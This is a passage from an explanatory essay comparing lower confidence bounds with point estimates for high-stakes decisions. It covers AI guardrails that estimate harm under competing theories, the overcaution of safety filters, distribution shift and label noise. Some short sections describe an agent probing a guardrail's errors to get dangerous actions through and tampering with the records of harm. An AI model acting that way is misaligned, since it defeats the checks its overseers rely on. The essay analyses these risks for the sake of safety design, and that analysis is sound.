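Kiyani and colleagues' theorem concerns uncertainty about what will happen, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead, whereas a lower bound on a calibrated probability concerns uncertainty about how often obstacles occur among similar images. More data reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. If the calibrated probability is exactly 0.98 and a guarantee for each image has to hold with 99% probability, the prediction set must include both a clear road and an obstacle, even as the engineer labels more images and the lower bound rises towards 0.98.

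The theorem therefore does not justify the lower-bound rule. A result in Andrews and Chen's *Certified Decisions* (2025) comes closer, because it covers unknown quantities such as the calibrated probability itself. In their setup, an analyst recommends a decision and gives an upper limit on its loss that must hold with probability 1 − α over the data. The decision's worst loss over a 1 − α confidence set always meets this requirement.

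For 50 successes in 50 cases, the 95% confidence set for the calibrated probability runs from 0.942 to 1. The expected loss from speeding up is therefore at most 4.82 with 95% confidence, and the loss from staying slow is zero. A decision-maker who chooses the action with the smaller upper limit on expected loss speeds up only if the lower end of the set is at least 0.99, which is the lower-bound rule.

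The rule thus suits people who dislike not knowing the probability, a preference called ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because red and black would both need a probability below one half in the second urn.

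In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave such preferences a formal basis. Their decision-maker holds a set of priors, computes each action's expected utility under every prior, and picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. With a single prior, this reduces to maximising expected utility.

How cautious this makes someone depends on the set of priors. Suppose an engineer can't decide between the Jeffreys and uniform priors. At t = 0.99, she acts once both posterior means reach the threshold, which takes 98 straight successes, whereas the 95% lower bound requires 299. Being unsure which of these two priors to use therefore justifies only part of the caution that the bound imposes.

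Ambiguity aversion can also lead someone to choose chemical A and double the risk of cancer. Its defenders can answer that the example depends on knowing that B has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Nichols and Zeckhauser admit that such probabilities can't be judged objectively for several steps in estimating cancer risks, and they recommend asking several experts for subjective ones. The disagreement is then over whether to average the experts' answers when they differ or plan for the worst of them.

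### When one estimate drives many decisions

Uncertainty about the probability can matter even to someone with a single prior if she repeats the decision before learning how it turned out. Of the two groups discussed earlier, one is known to be at 0.992, and the other has a 90% chance of being at 0.999 and a 10% chance of being at 0.929. Over 10,000 actions, both have an expected total gain of 2,000. The first group's total will typically differ from that by about 900. The second group's total will be close to either +9,000 or −61,000, because the same error in the estimate affects every action.

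An operator who values every unit of gain and loss equally should still be indifferent between the groups. But if a loss of more than 50,000 would bankrupt her, she should prefer the first group. She is still maximizing expected utility, but her utility falls steeply near bankruptcy, so she now needs to know how likely very low values of p are.

She can answer that question by comparing a lower bound with 0.94 rather than 0.99. Ten thousand actions lose 50,000 on average when p is 0.94, so she should require both a posterior mean of at least 0.99 and a lower bound of at least 0.94. A record of 50 out of 50 gives a lower bound of 0.942, which is high enough, but its posterior mean of 0.981 is too low.

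Nichols and Zeckhauser discuss shared errors using two pesticides that would each reach a million people. One would cause about ten cancers a year. The other has a 5% chance of causing 100 a year and a 95% chance of causing none, so it causes half as many on average. They doubt that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. If the single accident is worse, they argue that regulators should give it more weight instead of inflating its probability. This is a fair reply for deaths, but it does not apply to the operator, who loses more than money when she goes bankrupt.

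Shared errors do the most damage when outcomes arrive late. At p = 0.929, the first 100 actions produce an average of about seven failures, compared with 0.1 at p = 0.999, so an operator who sees results promptly can stop after losing about 600 instead of 61,000.

### When the plug-in rule is also the cautious choice

The theorem about calibrated forecasts requires forecasts to be accurate at every score. The October 2025 result by Kiyani and colleagues requires only decision calibration, meaning that forecasts are right on average on each side of the threshold. Under that condition, even someone who plans for the worst case can do no better than the plug-in rule.

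This holds because the plug-in rule takes the same action in every case above the threshold, so its expected utility there depends only on the average frequency, which the condition fixes. The same is true below the threshold, so the plug-in rule has the same expected utility in every situation that fits the condition. In one of those situations, every forecast is exactly right, and no other policy based on the forecasts can do better than the plug-in rule. Every other policy's worst case is therefore no better than the plug-in rule's.

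Further guarantees do not change the best policy. One set of forecasts can meet the condition for many users with different thresholds at once. With weaker guarantees, the best policy becomes more cautious, and if nothing is known about the forecasts, the best policy is to ignore them and plan for the worst outcome.

In an intermediate case that resembles ordinary practice, an engineer divides the forecasts into bins and knows only that the average is right in each bin. The policy with the best worst case then responds to the bin's average, not to the lowest value that a case in the bin might have. In a test on house-price data with a still weaker guarantee, the cautious policy slightly lowered average utility under ordinary conditions, from 0.216 to 0.207, but raised it from 0.155 to 0.166 under the conditions worst for the plug-in rule.

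The October result strengthens the case for point estimates, since even a pessimist has no reason to adjust forecasts that are right on average on each side of the threshold. Bounds still have a clear role, because the theorem assumes these averages are known exactly, and someone has to establish that they are right. If the forecasts above the threshold could all be too high, the proof fails, and cut-offs like those of Rothblum and Yona become relevant again.

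Checking an average takes far less data than checking every score. Suppose ten score groups have forecasts above 0.99 and 300 calibration cases each. For separate 95% lower bounds that hold for all ten groups at once, each group would need at least 528 cases to reach 0.99, so none could pass. A single lower bound on all 3,000 cases reaches 0.99 with up to 20 failures. This shows, with 95% confidence, that acting on all ten groups does not lose on average, though one group may still be worth refusing.

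## Should an AI guardrail use the expected or the worst plausible probability of harm?

An AI guardrail is a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks the ones it rates as too dangerous. In a new situation, it may have no similar past cases from which to estimate the probability of harm. It then has to predict harm from a theory of how the world works, and several theories may fit the data.

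*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of harm gives a point estimate, which is too low if the member who is right is in an alarmed minority. Using the most alarmed member's estimate never understates the risk, but a single eccentric could then block everything. The paper therefore uses the estimate of the most alarmed member whose theory is still plausible.

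The guardrail refuses an action if its probability of harm exceeds a limit C. This limit corresponds to 1 − t, where t is the minimum probability of safety required to act. Each theory's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the observed data. Suppose three theories remain and C is 1%.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
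| Mild | 90% | 0.1% |
| Worrying | 9% | 2% |
| Alarming | 1% | 50% |

The weighted average is 0.77%, so a guardrail that averages permits the action. A guardrail that follows the alarming theory refuses it.

### A bound for independent data

Bengio and colleagues prove that if the observations are independent draws from one source, and the true theory is among the candidates with a prior weight above zero, its posterior weight approaches 1 as observations accumulate. They define the cautious theory as the one with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. In the example, this is the alarming theory. After enough observations, the cautious theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

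Once the true theory has the highest weight, the cautious theory cannot have a higher one. But the cautious theory's weight times its probability of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true theory, so its probability of harm must be at least as high.

The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough, and an engineer cannot tell from the data whether she has enough. The average also approaches the true probability as the true theory's weight approaches 1, so the bound helps most while that weight is modestly larger than any other theory's.

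### A bound for dependent data

An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions. If it never tries an action, its observations can't distinguish between theories that disagree only about that action, so the true theory may never get more weight than the others. But with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never drops below δ times its prior weight.

The proof works like the one for betting bounds, where a gambler who bets at fair odds has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. Bengio and colleagues prove that 1 divided by the true theory's weight never rises on average, so the weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its starting value.

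A parameter α determines which theories count as plausible. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the theories above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

| Rule | Theories used | Estimate of harm | Decision at C = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible, α = 0.5 | Mild | 0.1% | Permit |
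| Average | All three | 0.77% | Permit |
| Worst plausible, α = 0.05 | Mild and worrying | 2% | Refuse |
| Worst plausible, α = 0.005 | All three | 50% | Refuse |

With a large α, the "worst plausible" estimate can be lower than the average, because it ignores theories that the average still includes. The estimate is a genuine bound only if

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory then stays among the plausible ones at every step, so the highest estimate is never below the true probability.

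This condition is hard to meet. With 1,000 equally weighted theories and δ = 5%, α must be below 0.00005. Some priors halve a theory's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. Under such a prior, if the true theory takes 100 bits, α must be below about 4 × 10⁻³² for the same δ. An engineer also does not know the true theory's prior weight, because she does not know which theory is true. Considering more theories makes it more likely that the true one is included, but leaves less weight for each.

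Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound without α, which divides the cautious theory's product by δ times the true theory's prior weight. With 1,000 equally weighted theories and δ = 5%, this multiplies the product by 20,000, so the bound will often exceed 1 and rule out nothing.

### If no theory is true

Both bounds require the true theory to be among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using a fair coin and two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. As the tosses continue, the posterior never settles but keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

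Suppose the two theories put a fair coin's chance of heads at 70% and 30%. After 100 tosses, a surplus of ten heads or ten tails is ordinary, yet it favours one of these wrong theories over the other by about 4,800 to 1. If the favoured theory gives a dangerous action a low probability of harm, the average will be too low, and so will the worst plausible estimate unless α is small enough to keep the other theory.

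### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each of the ten arms had a random set of up to ten features. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list, and each payout also included random noise. The agent knew each arm's features but not the list. Each possible list was one theory, and the agent started by treating all 1,024 as equally likely.

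If a payout exceeded a fixed level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The most profitable arms were therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail refused all ten arms.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four types of guardrail, at several values of C.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
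| Knows the true list | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average over theories | No deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C, usually less reward than knowing the list |
| Worst plausible theory, α near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, because it refused almost everything |
| Worst plausible theory, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Worst plausible theory, α near 1 | Few refusals and frequent deaths |
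| Cautious theory from the independent-data bound | About as restrictive as α near 0 |

Even the guardrail that had access to the list allowed many deaths at C = 0.1, because the limit applies to each step separately. If every action has a 10% chance of exploding, an agent that takes 25 actions dies 93% of the time. Keeping the risk for a 25-step episode to 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per step.

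A small α blocks so much because of the experiment's settings. The explosion level was the expected average reward of the best arm, about 4.1. At the first step all the lists are equally likely, so with a small α the guardrail evaluates each arm using the list on which all of its features add to the reward. For an arm with five features, that gives an 81% chance of an explosion, while the average over all lists is 14%. At C = 0.1, the guardrail permits only arms with at most two features, and 57% of episodes have no such arm. Averaging permits arms with up to four features, and fewer than 1% of episodes have none.

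Some of averaging's safety at small C also comes from refusals. At C = 0.01, it too permits only arms with at most two features at the first step.

A separate test measured how often the worst plausible estimate was at least as high as the true probability. With 1,024 equally likely lists, the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001, so the middling values of α probably had no guarantee. Estimates with a large α were too high far more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for fairly safe actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, estimates with a large α were usually too low.

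The experiment's design favours averaging because it drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. The average was therefore a correct posterior mean and needed no further caution. The main reason to prefer the bound is that the prior may be wrong, and the experiment did not test that case.

### When the average is already cautious

A theory with posterior weight w and harm probability h adds wh to the expected probability of harm. If wh exceeds the threshold C, the guardrail refuses the action whatever the other theories predict. At C = 0.1%, for example, a theory under which harm is certain is enough to block the action once its weight exceeds 0.1%.

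Switching from the average to the worst plausible theory therefore matters most when several theories give moderately high estimates, or when an alarming theory has a weight below C/h. In the second case, the average already accounts for the risk if the small weight is right, but someone who suspects that the prior gave the theory too little weight has a reason to use the bound.

### How much safe behaviour a filter refuses

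Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit overcaution. Some simple theories may classify harmless actions as harmful, and no amount of data will rule them out if they make the same predictions as the true theory about everything the agent observes. They mention one possible remedy, which is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

Some overcaution is unavoidable for certain policies on what a language model may output. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if no algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The proof does not show how often a guardrail would block permissible outputs in practice.

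*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures overcaution in robot safety filters that learn from data. In the simulation, a program steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The program plans with a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. A filter checks each action and brakes the ball if it predicts a collision.

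The table compares three filters by the share of safe actions each refused. The first filter uses the world model's own numbers. The second does the same, but its world model also trains on labels that mark actions as safe or hazardous. The third uses a separate network that learns from the labels alone. Each filter's cut-off was set using about 600 hazardous actions so that the filter would accept at most a fraction δ of such actions, averaged over calibration sets.

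| Hazardous actions the filter may accept (δ) | World model's numbers | World model trained with labels | Separate safety network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 20.5% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |

At δ = 2%, the separate network roughly halved the refusals without accepting noticeably more hazards. The difference came from the filters' inputs. The images showed the block, but the world model's numbers did not record its position. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the first filter never distinguished the safe scene from the hazardous one, while the third did so in 86% of pairs. The first filter accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, compared with 1.8% of all hazards.

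Mootz and colleagues also calculated a minimum level of overcaution. They grouped similar situations and actions into cells and measured the share of safe actions that fell in cells also containing a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and allows no recorded hazard must refuse at least that share of safe actions, which was 96% to 97% for the world model's numbers and 44% to 46% for the separate network. The trained filters refused fewer safe actions because they could make different decisions within a cell and allow a few hazards.

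Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of all episodes and the block in 11%. At δ = 2%, the first filter cut these collisions to 1% and 3%, but the ball reached only 39% of the goals. With the separate network, the ball still reached 72% of the goals, and it hit a wall in 6% of episodes and the block in 1%.

The results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration used random actions, so the limit on accepted hazards does not strictly cover actions chosen by a planner. That limit restricts the share of hazardous actions that a filter accepts, whereas C restricts the chance that an accepted action is hazardous. About 17% of the recorded actions were hazardous, so at δ = 2% roughly 0.5% of the actions each filter accepted would be hazardous.

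### Agents that exploit errors in the estimate

In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and its errors affect both the average and the worst plausible estimate. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the network. If the network wrongly passes one dangerous action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 dangerous actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

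An agent could also interfere with the records of harm. One theory might predict when harm happens, and another when the system records harm. While the recording works, they make identical predictions, so no data can favour either. With a small enough α, both stay plausible. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can refuse the first attempt. A guardrail that averages over theories also refuses it if the first theory's weight is above C. But if tampering succeeds, the false records count as evidence against the correct theory.

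### LawZero's later design

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that works on safe AI, in June 2025. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes a guardrail that rejects an agent's action if it is likely to cause harm. A "Scientist AI" that makes predictions but pursues no goals would estimate the probability of harm. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction.

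*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal case for using the expected probability of harm. The predictor aims to approximate the posterior average over theories, and the guardrail compares that estimate with a threshold instead of searching for the worst plausible theory. The design adds a safety margin for the predictor's errors. For example, if the estimate is very likely to be within 0.002 of the exact posterior probability, a guardrail with a limit of 0.01 can refuse anything with an estimate above 0.008.

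This margin covers errors in computing the average but not the possibility that the average itself is wrong. The argument for accuracy still assumes that a correct theory is among the candidates, and the predictor may be overconfident on rare questions. The paper leaves to future work a method for estimating the error in each case and adjusting the threshold to match.

The main theorem concerns the danger that training produces a predictor that helps cause harm. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. In the paper's example, a chatbot could harm 100 users only if the guardrail made 100 mistakes for each of them. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. An outside agent that searches for mistakes could coordinate them, and the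 theorem does not cover such attacks. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the safety case does not cover one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

The guardrail measures how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, raises the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds). An answer that raises the risk from 0.01% to 0.02% increases the log-odds by 0.69, while one that raises it from 10% to 11% increases them by only 0.11. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore block the first answer and release the second, although the second adds 100 times as much risk. Someone who wants to limit expected harm would release the first and block the second.

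Small increases can also add up over many answers. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects were additive, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold. The paper assumes that the total risk stays acceptable and notes that a real system would have to establish this separately, for example by dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers.

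## What does a lower bound fail to guarantee?

A lower bound allows only for the chance that a finite calibration set contains too few failures by luck. It does not rule out that a single case is much riskier than others with the same score, that new cases differ from the calibration cases, or that the calibration labels are wrong or repeat one another.

### One case among many with the same score

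Suppose 98% of the images in the car's top score group show clear weather and 2% show fog. The road is clear in 99.8% of the clear-weather images and 90% of the fog images, so the calibrated probability for the group is 0.996. With enough labelled images, a lower bound for the group will exceed 0.99. But with G = 1 and L = 99, speeding up in fog still loses 9 on average, so a bound that is correct for the group does not protect someone who drives mostly in fog.

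An engineer who can recognize fog can calibrate the foggy images separately, but she can't keep dividing the images into smaller groups until the bound applies to each image individually. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considers intervals that must, at least 95% of the time, contain the probability that a new case's label is 1, whatever process produced the data. If no two cases are identical, any such interval must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. When every case has a probability of 0.5, the interval must therefore run from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

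Barber also derives a minimum average length for these intervals that does not depend on the size of the calibration set. If every case has a probability of 0.99, the minimum is 0.10 at 95% confidence and 0.50 at 99% confidence.

With one label per case, a group in which every case succeeds 99% of the time looks the same as one in which 99% of cases always succeed and 1% always fail. Suppose an engineer gives every case in such a group the same lower bound, and allows it to be too high for at most 5% of cases. The bound can't exceed

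1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.80,

because just over 5% of the cases might succeed barely 80% of the time while the rest always succeed. If she allows it to be too high for only 1% of cases, the highest valid bound is zero.

Making no assumptions about the data requires grouping scores for the same reason. Gupta and colleagues prove that the groups must be countable, meaning that they could be listed one by one. Binning and isotonic calibration can meet this condition, but logistic calibration does not because it maps one continuous range of scores to another.

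*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) explains that even the average calibration error of a continuous score can't be estimated without assumptions. Its first remedy is to assume that the calibrated probability rises with the score, or at least doesn't move up and down too much. Its second is to add random noise of size h to the scores, which limits the slope of the calibration curve to 1/(2h). For a threshold of 0.99, the noise must be much smaller than 0.01, or it will often push scores across the threshold. With h = 0.001, the slope can still be as high as 500, so the probability could climb from 0.5 to 1 over a score range of 0.001.

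### Two labels for the same case

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, get round Barber's result by collecting two independent labels for each input. If every input succeeds 99% of the time, both labels are failures for one input in 10,000. If 1% of inputs always fail, both are failures for one in 100. In general, the covariance of the two labels within a group equals the variance of the inputs' true probabilities:

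Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Var(p).

"Experts Don't Cheat" trains a model to predict two independent labels for the same input, showing it the first before it predicts the second. If the model's probabilities for an input are already correct, seeing the first label doesn't improve its prediction of the second, so any improvement measures the error in those probabilities. In a test on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, the paper's better model estimated the squared error of its own probabilities at 0.054, and the true figure was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks estimated 0.014 when the true figure was 0.053.

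The model's variance estimate V may itself be wrong, so Johnson and colleagues use a calibration set of label pairs to compute a correction factor γ. With high probability over calibration sets, the true probability is then within

√(γV/β)

of the estimate for all but a fraction β of inputs. V also has a minimum value, which was 0.0004 in an example with a million pairs. With γ = 1 and β = 5%, the interval extends at least 0.089 on either side, so an estimate of 0.99 comes with a lower limit of about 0.90. This is far too low for a threshold of 0.99.

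The guarantee is still an average over inputs, so the 5% of inputs outside their intervals could all be foggy images. Many outcomes also can't have two independent labels. Two doctors can read the same scan, but whether a patient survives an operation can be observed only once.

### When the population changes

Suppose the engineer calibrates the top score group in summer, when 2% of its images show fog, and the car then drives in winter, when 40% do. The road is clear as often as before in each kind of weather, but the group's calibrated probability falls from 0.996 to 0.959. At that probability, speeding up loses about 3.1 on average.

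| Calibration cases | Failures | Observed frequency | 95% lower bound | Bound's excess over the winter probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.9960 | 0.9909 | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.9960 | 0.9948 | 3.6 points |
| 100,000 | 400 | 0.9960 | 0.9957 | 3.7 points |

With 10,000 cases, the bound is only 0.12 percentage points below the observed frequency, and in winter both are more than 3.5 points too high. Collecting more summer images makes the bound slightly worse for winter, because it narrows the gap between the bound and the observed frequency. The bound of 0.942 from 50 cases, all correct, would have been low enough for winter, but only because the engineer had so little data.

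The same problem occurs when language models are applied to a new task. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, chose confidence cut-offs on school science questions to keep the error rate below 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

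Three of the five models had no certified cut-off even on the science questions, so the test is mostly evidence about plug-in rules. But the best model, Qwen2.5-14B, had one that accepted 99.8% of the science questions. Since this model gets 21.5% of all TruthfulQA questions wrong, its certified cut-off would probably have failed there too. A new certified cut-off, calibrated on TruthfulQA, accepted 43.6% of the questions with an error rate of 14.2%.

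Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested certified cut-offs on new datasets where the model's overall error rate was above the limit. They exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. Any rule must abstain often in this situation. If the overall error rate is μ and the limit is α, the system must refuse at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the cases, even with scores that rank the answers perfectly. With μ = 5% and α = 1%, this is about 4%. Real scores require more refusals, and a cut-off from the old data gives no indication of how many.

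Kotte also tested gradual change. Fixed cut-offs exceeded the limit in 60% of configurations, compared with 4% for cut-offs adjusted after each labelled answer. The 4% figure needs checking, because the printed formula lowers the cut-off after an error, which would let more answers through.

Certified cut-offs can still work under milder changes. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) certified cut-offs on familiar tasks with a 10% error limit and δ = 10%, then tested them in nine changed settings, such as new topics, different proportions of each answer, and reworded options. The error rate exceeded the limit in 4 of 27 tests with a small model and 6 of 27 with a larger one. Most of the changes did little harm, since the average error rate among accepted answers was only 5% to 6%.

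The exceptions were bank customers' requests and financial news. Of the 5% of answers in which the small model was most confident, between 30% and 60% were wrong, so even a very strict cut-off would have failed. Tightening the limit to 5% produced no violations, but only because the system refused nearly every case.

A guarantee can fail just because the mix of easy and hard cases changes. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a shift towards harder questions made a single certified cut-off exceed its limit in 31% to 39% of trials. Separate cut-offs for each difficulty group stayed at or near the limit. In another of the paper's tests, though, separate cut-offs by subject and difficulty reduced the acceptance rate from 85% to 48%.

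*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reports that cut-offs transferred successfully to new tools for AI agents that call software tools. Separate cut-offs for each field of a tool call, set using three sets of tools, stayed within a 2% limit on an unseen fourth set in all 24 conditions. A single cut-off for all the fields did so in only 12. Cut-offs seem to transfer when a score means much the same in the old and new settings, but an engineer can't confirm this without some labels from the new setting.

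### Widening the bound to allow for change

An engineer can subtract an allowance for change in the population from the lower bound. One measure of this change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability in the old population and its probability in the new one. Among cases with the same score, the failure rate can rise by at most the distance between the old and new cases. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses the same idea to limit the share of cases that are both accepted and wrong, on average over calibration sets.

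In the fog example, the distance is 0.38, because the share of foggy images rises from 2% to 40%. Subtracting it from 0.9948 gives a bound of 0.61, far below the true winter probability of 0.959. At t = 0.99, any allowance above 0.01 rules out action, because subtracting it would bring even a bound of 1 below the threshold.

Under the narrower assumption that only the mix of images changes, and each kind of image keeps its own probability, the engineer can reweight the calibration cases to match the new mix. Gupta and colleagues extend their bounds for bins to this kind of shift. For winter, each foggy image counts 20 times and each clear one about 0.6 times. This corrects the estimate, but the 10,000 cases become only about as informative as 1,200, because so much of the weight falls on 200 foggy images. The engineer also has to know how common fog will be.

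In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much is lost by not knowing the new mix. They simulated 1,024 settings in which a system had to meet both an error limit and a minimum acceptance rate after a change.

| Method | Settings certified |
|---|---|
| Certificate with the exact weights | 583 |
| Certificate with estimated weights | 8 |
| Bound for the worst weights in an allowed range | 0 |

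None of these methods certified a rule that broke its limits. A plug-in rule failed a statistical check of the same guarantee in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues tested their certificate on a real change, from one set of reading questions to another based on news articles, it did not approve any cut-off.

*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows for two kinds of change at once, a small change in every case and a large change in a few. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measured how such allowances affect the size of sets of possible labels for distorted photographs. The sets grew steeply towards including every label as the allowance for small changes increased, and more slowly as the allowance for large changes in a few cases increased. Both approaches require someone to choose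 the allowances, and the calibration set contains no information about how much future data will differ from it.

### Wrong labels

Suppose a system's true success rate is 0.9995, the action threshold is 0.999, and 1% of the labels are wrong. Then 10,000 calibration cases will include about five real failures and about 100 successes mislabeled as failures, so the observed success rate will be about 0.9895. More data will bring the lower bound closer to that figure, so the system will never act, even though its true success rate exceeds the threshold.

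Labels that err in the model's favour are more dangerous than labels that err against it. Suppose annotators see the model's answers and approve all of them, including the 1% that are wrong. The record then shows no errors, and after 2,995 cases the 95% lower bound passes 0.999. The true success rate is still 0.99, so if a correct action gains G = 1 and a wrong one loses L = 999, each action loses 9 on average. If up to 1% of labels may be wrong in an unknown direction, even an unlimited record with no errors supports a lower bound of only 0.99.

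Error rates of this size are common in test sets. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that seven annotators spent about two years reviewing a widely used set of scanned documents and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. An automatic search for errors found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, because its model had learned the same mistakes from the labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that, in a set of difficult photographs, 42% to 48% of the five best models' apparent errors were on images with suspect labels. As models improve, wrong labels may account for a growing share of their recorded errors.

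*Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for the mistakes of a language model used as a judge. It estimates the judge's error rates on a small set of reliable labels, then adjusts the test for those rates and the uncertainty in them. This can save human labelling at moderate limits, but it is much harder at 0.999. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of good answers, the engineer has to know that rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. That takes roughly 27,000 reliable labels, which would be enough to test the model directly.

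Rechecking only the recorded failures takes less work. In the first example, that is about 105 of the 10,000 cases. This would remove the false failures, but it would not find failures recorded as successes.

### Calibration cases that repeat one another

The Clopper–Pearson calculation assumes that cases are independent. Suppose the car's calibration set has 1,000 images with no failures, taken from 50 drives with 20 images each. If the images were independent, the 95% lower bound would be 0.997. If the images from each drive are near-copies, there are effectively 50 cases, and the bound should be 0.942. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) proves that in conformal prediction, too, each cluster of identical cases counts as one case.

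Most clusters fall between these extremes. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the effective number of cases,

N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of cases, m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. For 600 segments of brain recordings in clusters of 20, with a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is about 48. With the same correlation, the car's 1,000 images are worth about 81, and the bound is roughly 0.96.

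Clustering does not always matter this much. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) tested a system that checks passport-style photographs, using several images of each person. Limiting the calibration set to three images per person gave the same result as using a random set of the same size. Sampling many drives or people is still safer than sampling many images of each, because the correlation is rarely known in advance.

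### Does a bound give false assurance?

Critics of lower bounds can argue that attaching "95% confidence" to a figure makes a system sound safer than it is. In the fog example, an operator who trusts the bound loses money all winter, just as she would have with the observed frequency. She may also watch the system less closely because she believes the bound accounts for the risk. None of the experiments above measured whether operators do this, so that part of the objection is conjecture.

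The lower bound is never above the observed frequency, so any change that makes the bound too high makes the observed frequency too high by more. But the bound's extra margin depends on the number of calibration cases, not on how much the population might change or how many labels might be wrong. With 10,000 cases, the margin covers about 3% of the drop from summer to winter.

The reply is also weaker against other point estimates, because a point estimate can include the chance of a change. If the engineer thinks there is a 5% chance of a foggy winter like this one, the expected probability is 0.994, and acting is still worthwhile at t = 0.99. If the engineer thinks the chance is above about 16%, acting is no longer worthwhile. An ordinary lower bound gives the same answer in both cases. The engineer may have little basis for choosing between 5% and 16%, but past winters are better evidence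 for that choice than another 90,000 summer images.

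## How have medicine, forensic science and document review chosen?

Doctors, forensic scientists and lawyers also make decisions that make sense only when an error is very unlikely. In each field, some people have proposed acting on a confidence bound, and others have objected to its consequences or to what it leaves out.

### Ruling out a blood clot without a scan

A blood clot in a deep vein of the leg can break loose, block an artery in the lung and kill. Scans can find such clots, but most people with suspicious symptoms don't have one. Doctors therefore score the symptoms first and measure D-dimer, a protein fragment that clots release into the blood. If both results are low enough, the patient goes home without a scan. Researchers follow these patients for three months. The share who prove to have a clot is the missed-clot rate, which medical papers call the failure rate.

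An older standard compares the missed-clot rate with the clot rate after a normal result from a trusted scan. Van der Hulle, van Es and colleagues (2017) put the clot rate after a normal angiogram, an X-ray of the lung's arteries, at 1.7% (95% interval 1.0% to 2.7%). *Excluding pulmonary embolism in primary care using the Wells-rule* tested two quick D-dimer tests on the records of 2,701 outpatients, and required an estimated missed-clot rate below 2% and an upper 95% limit below 2.7%.

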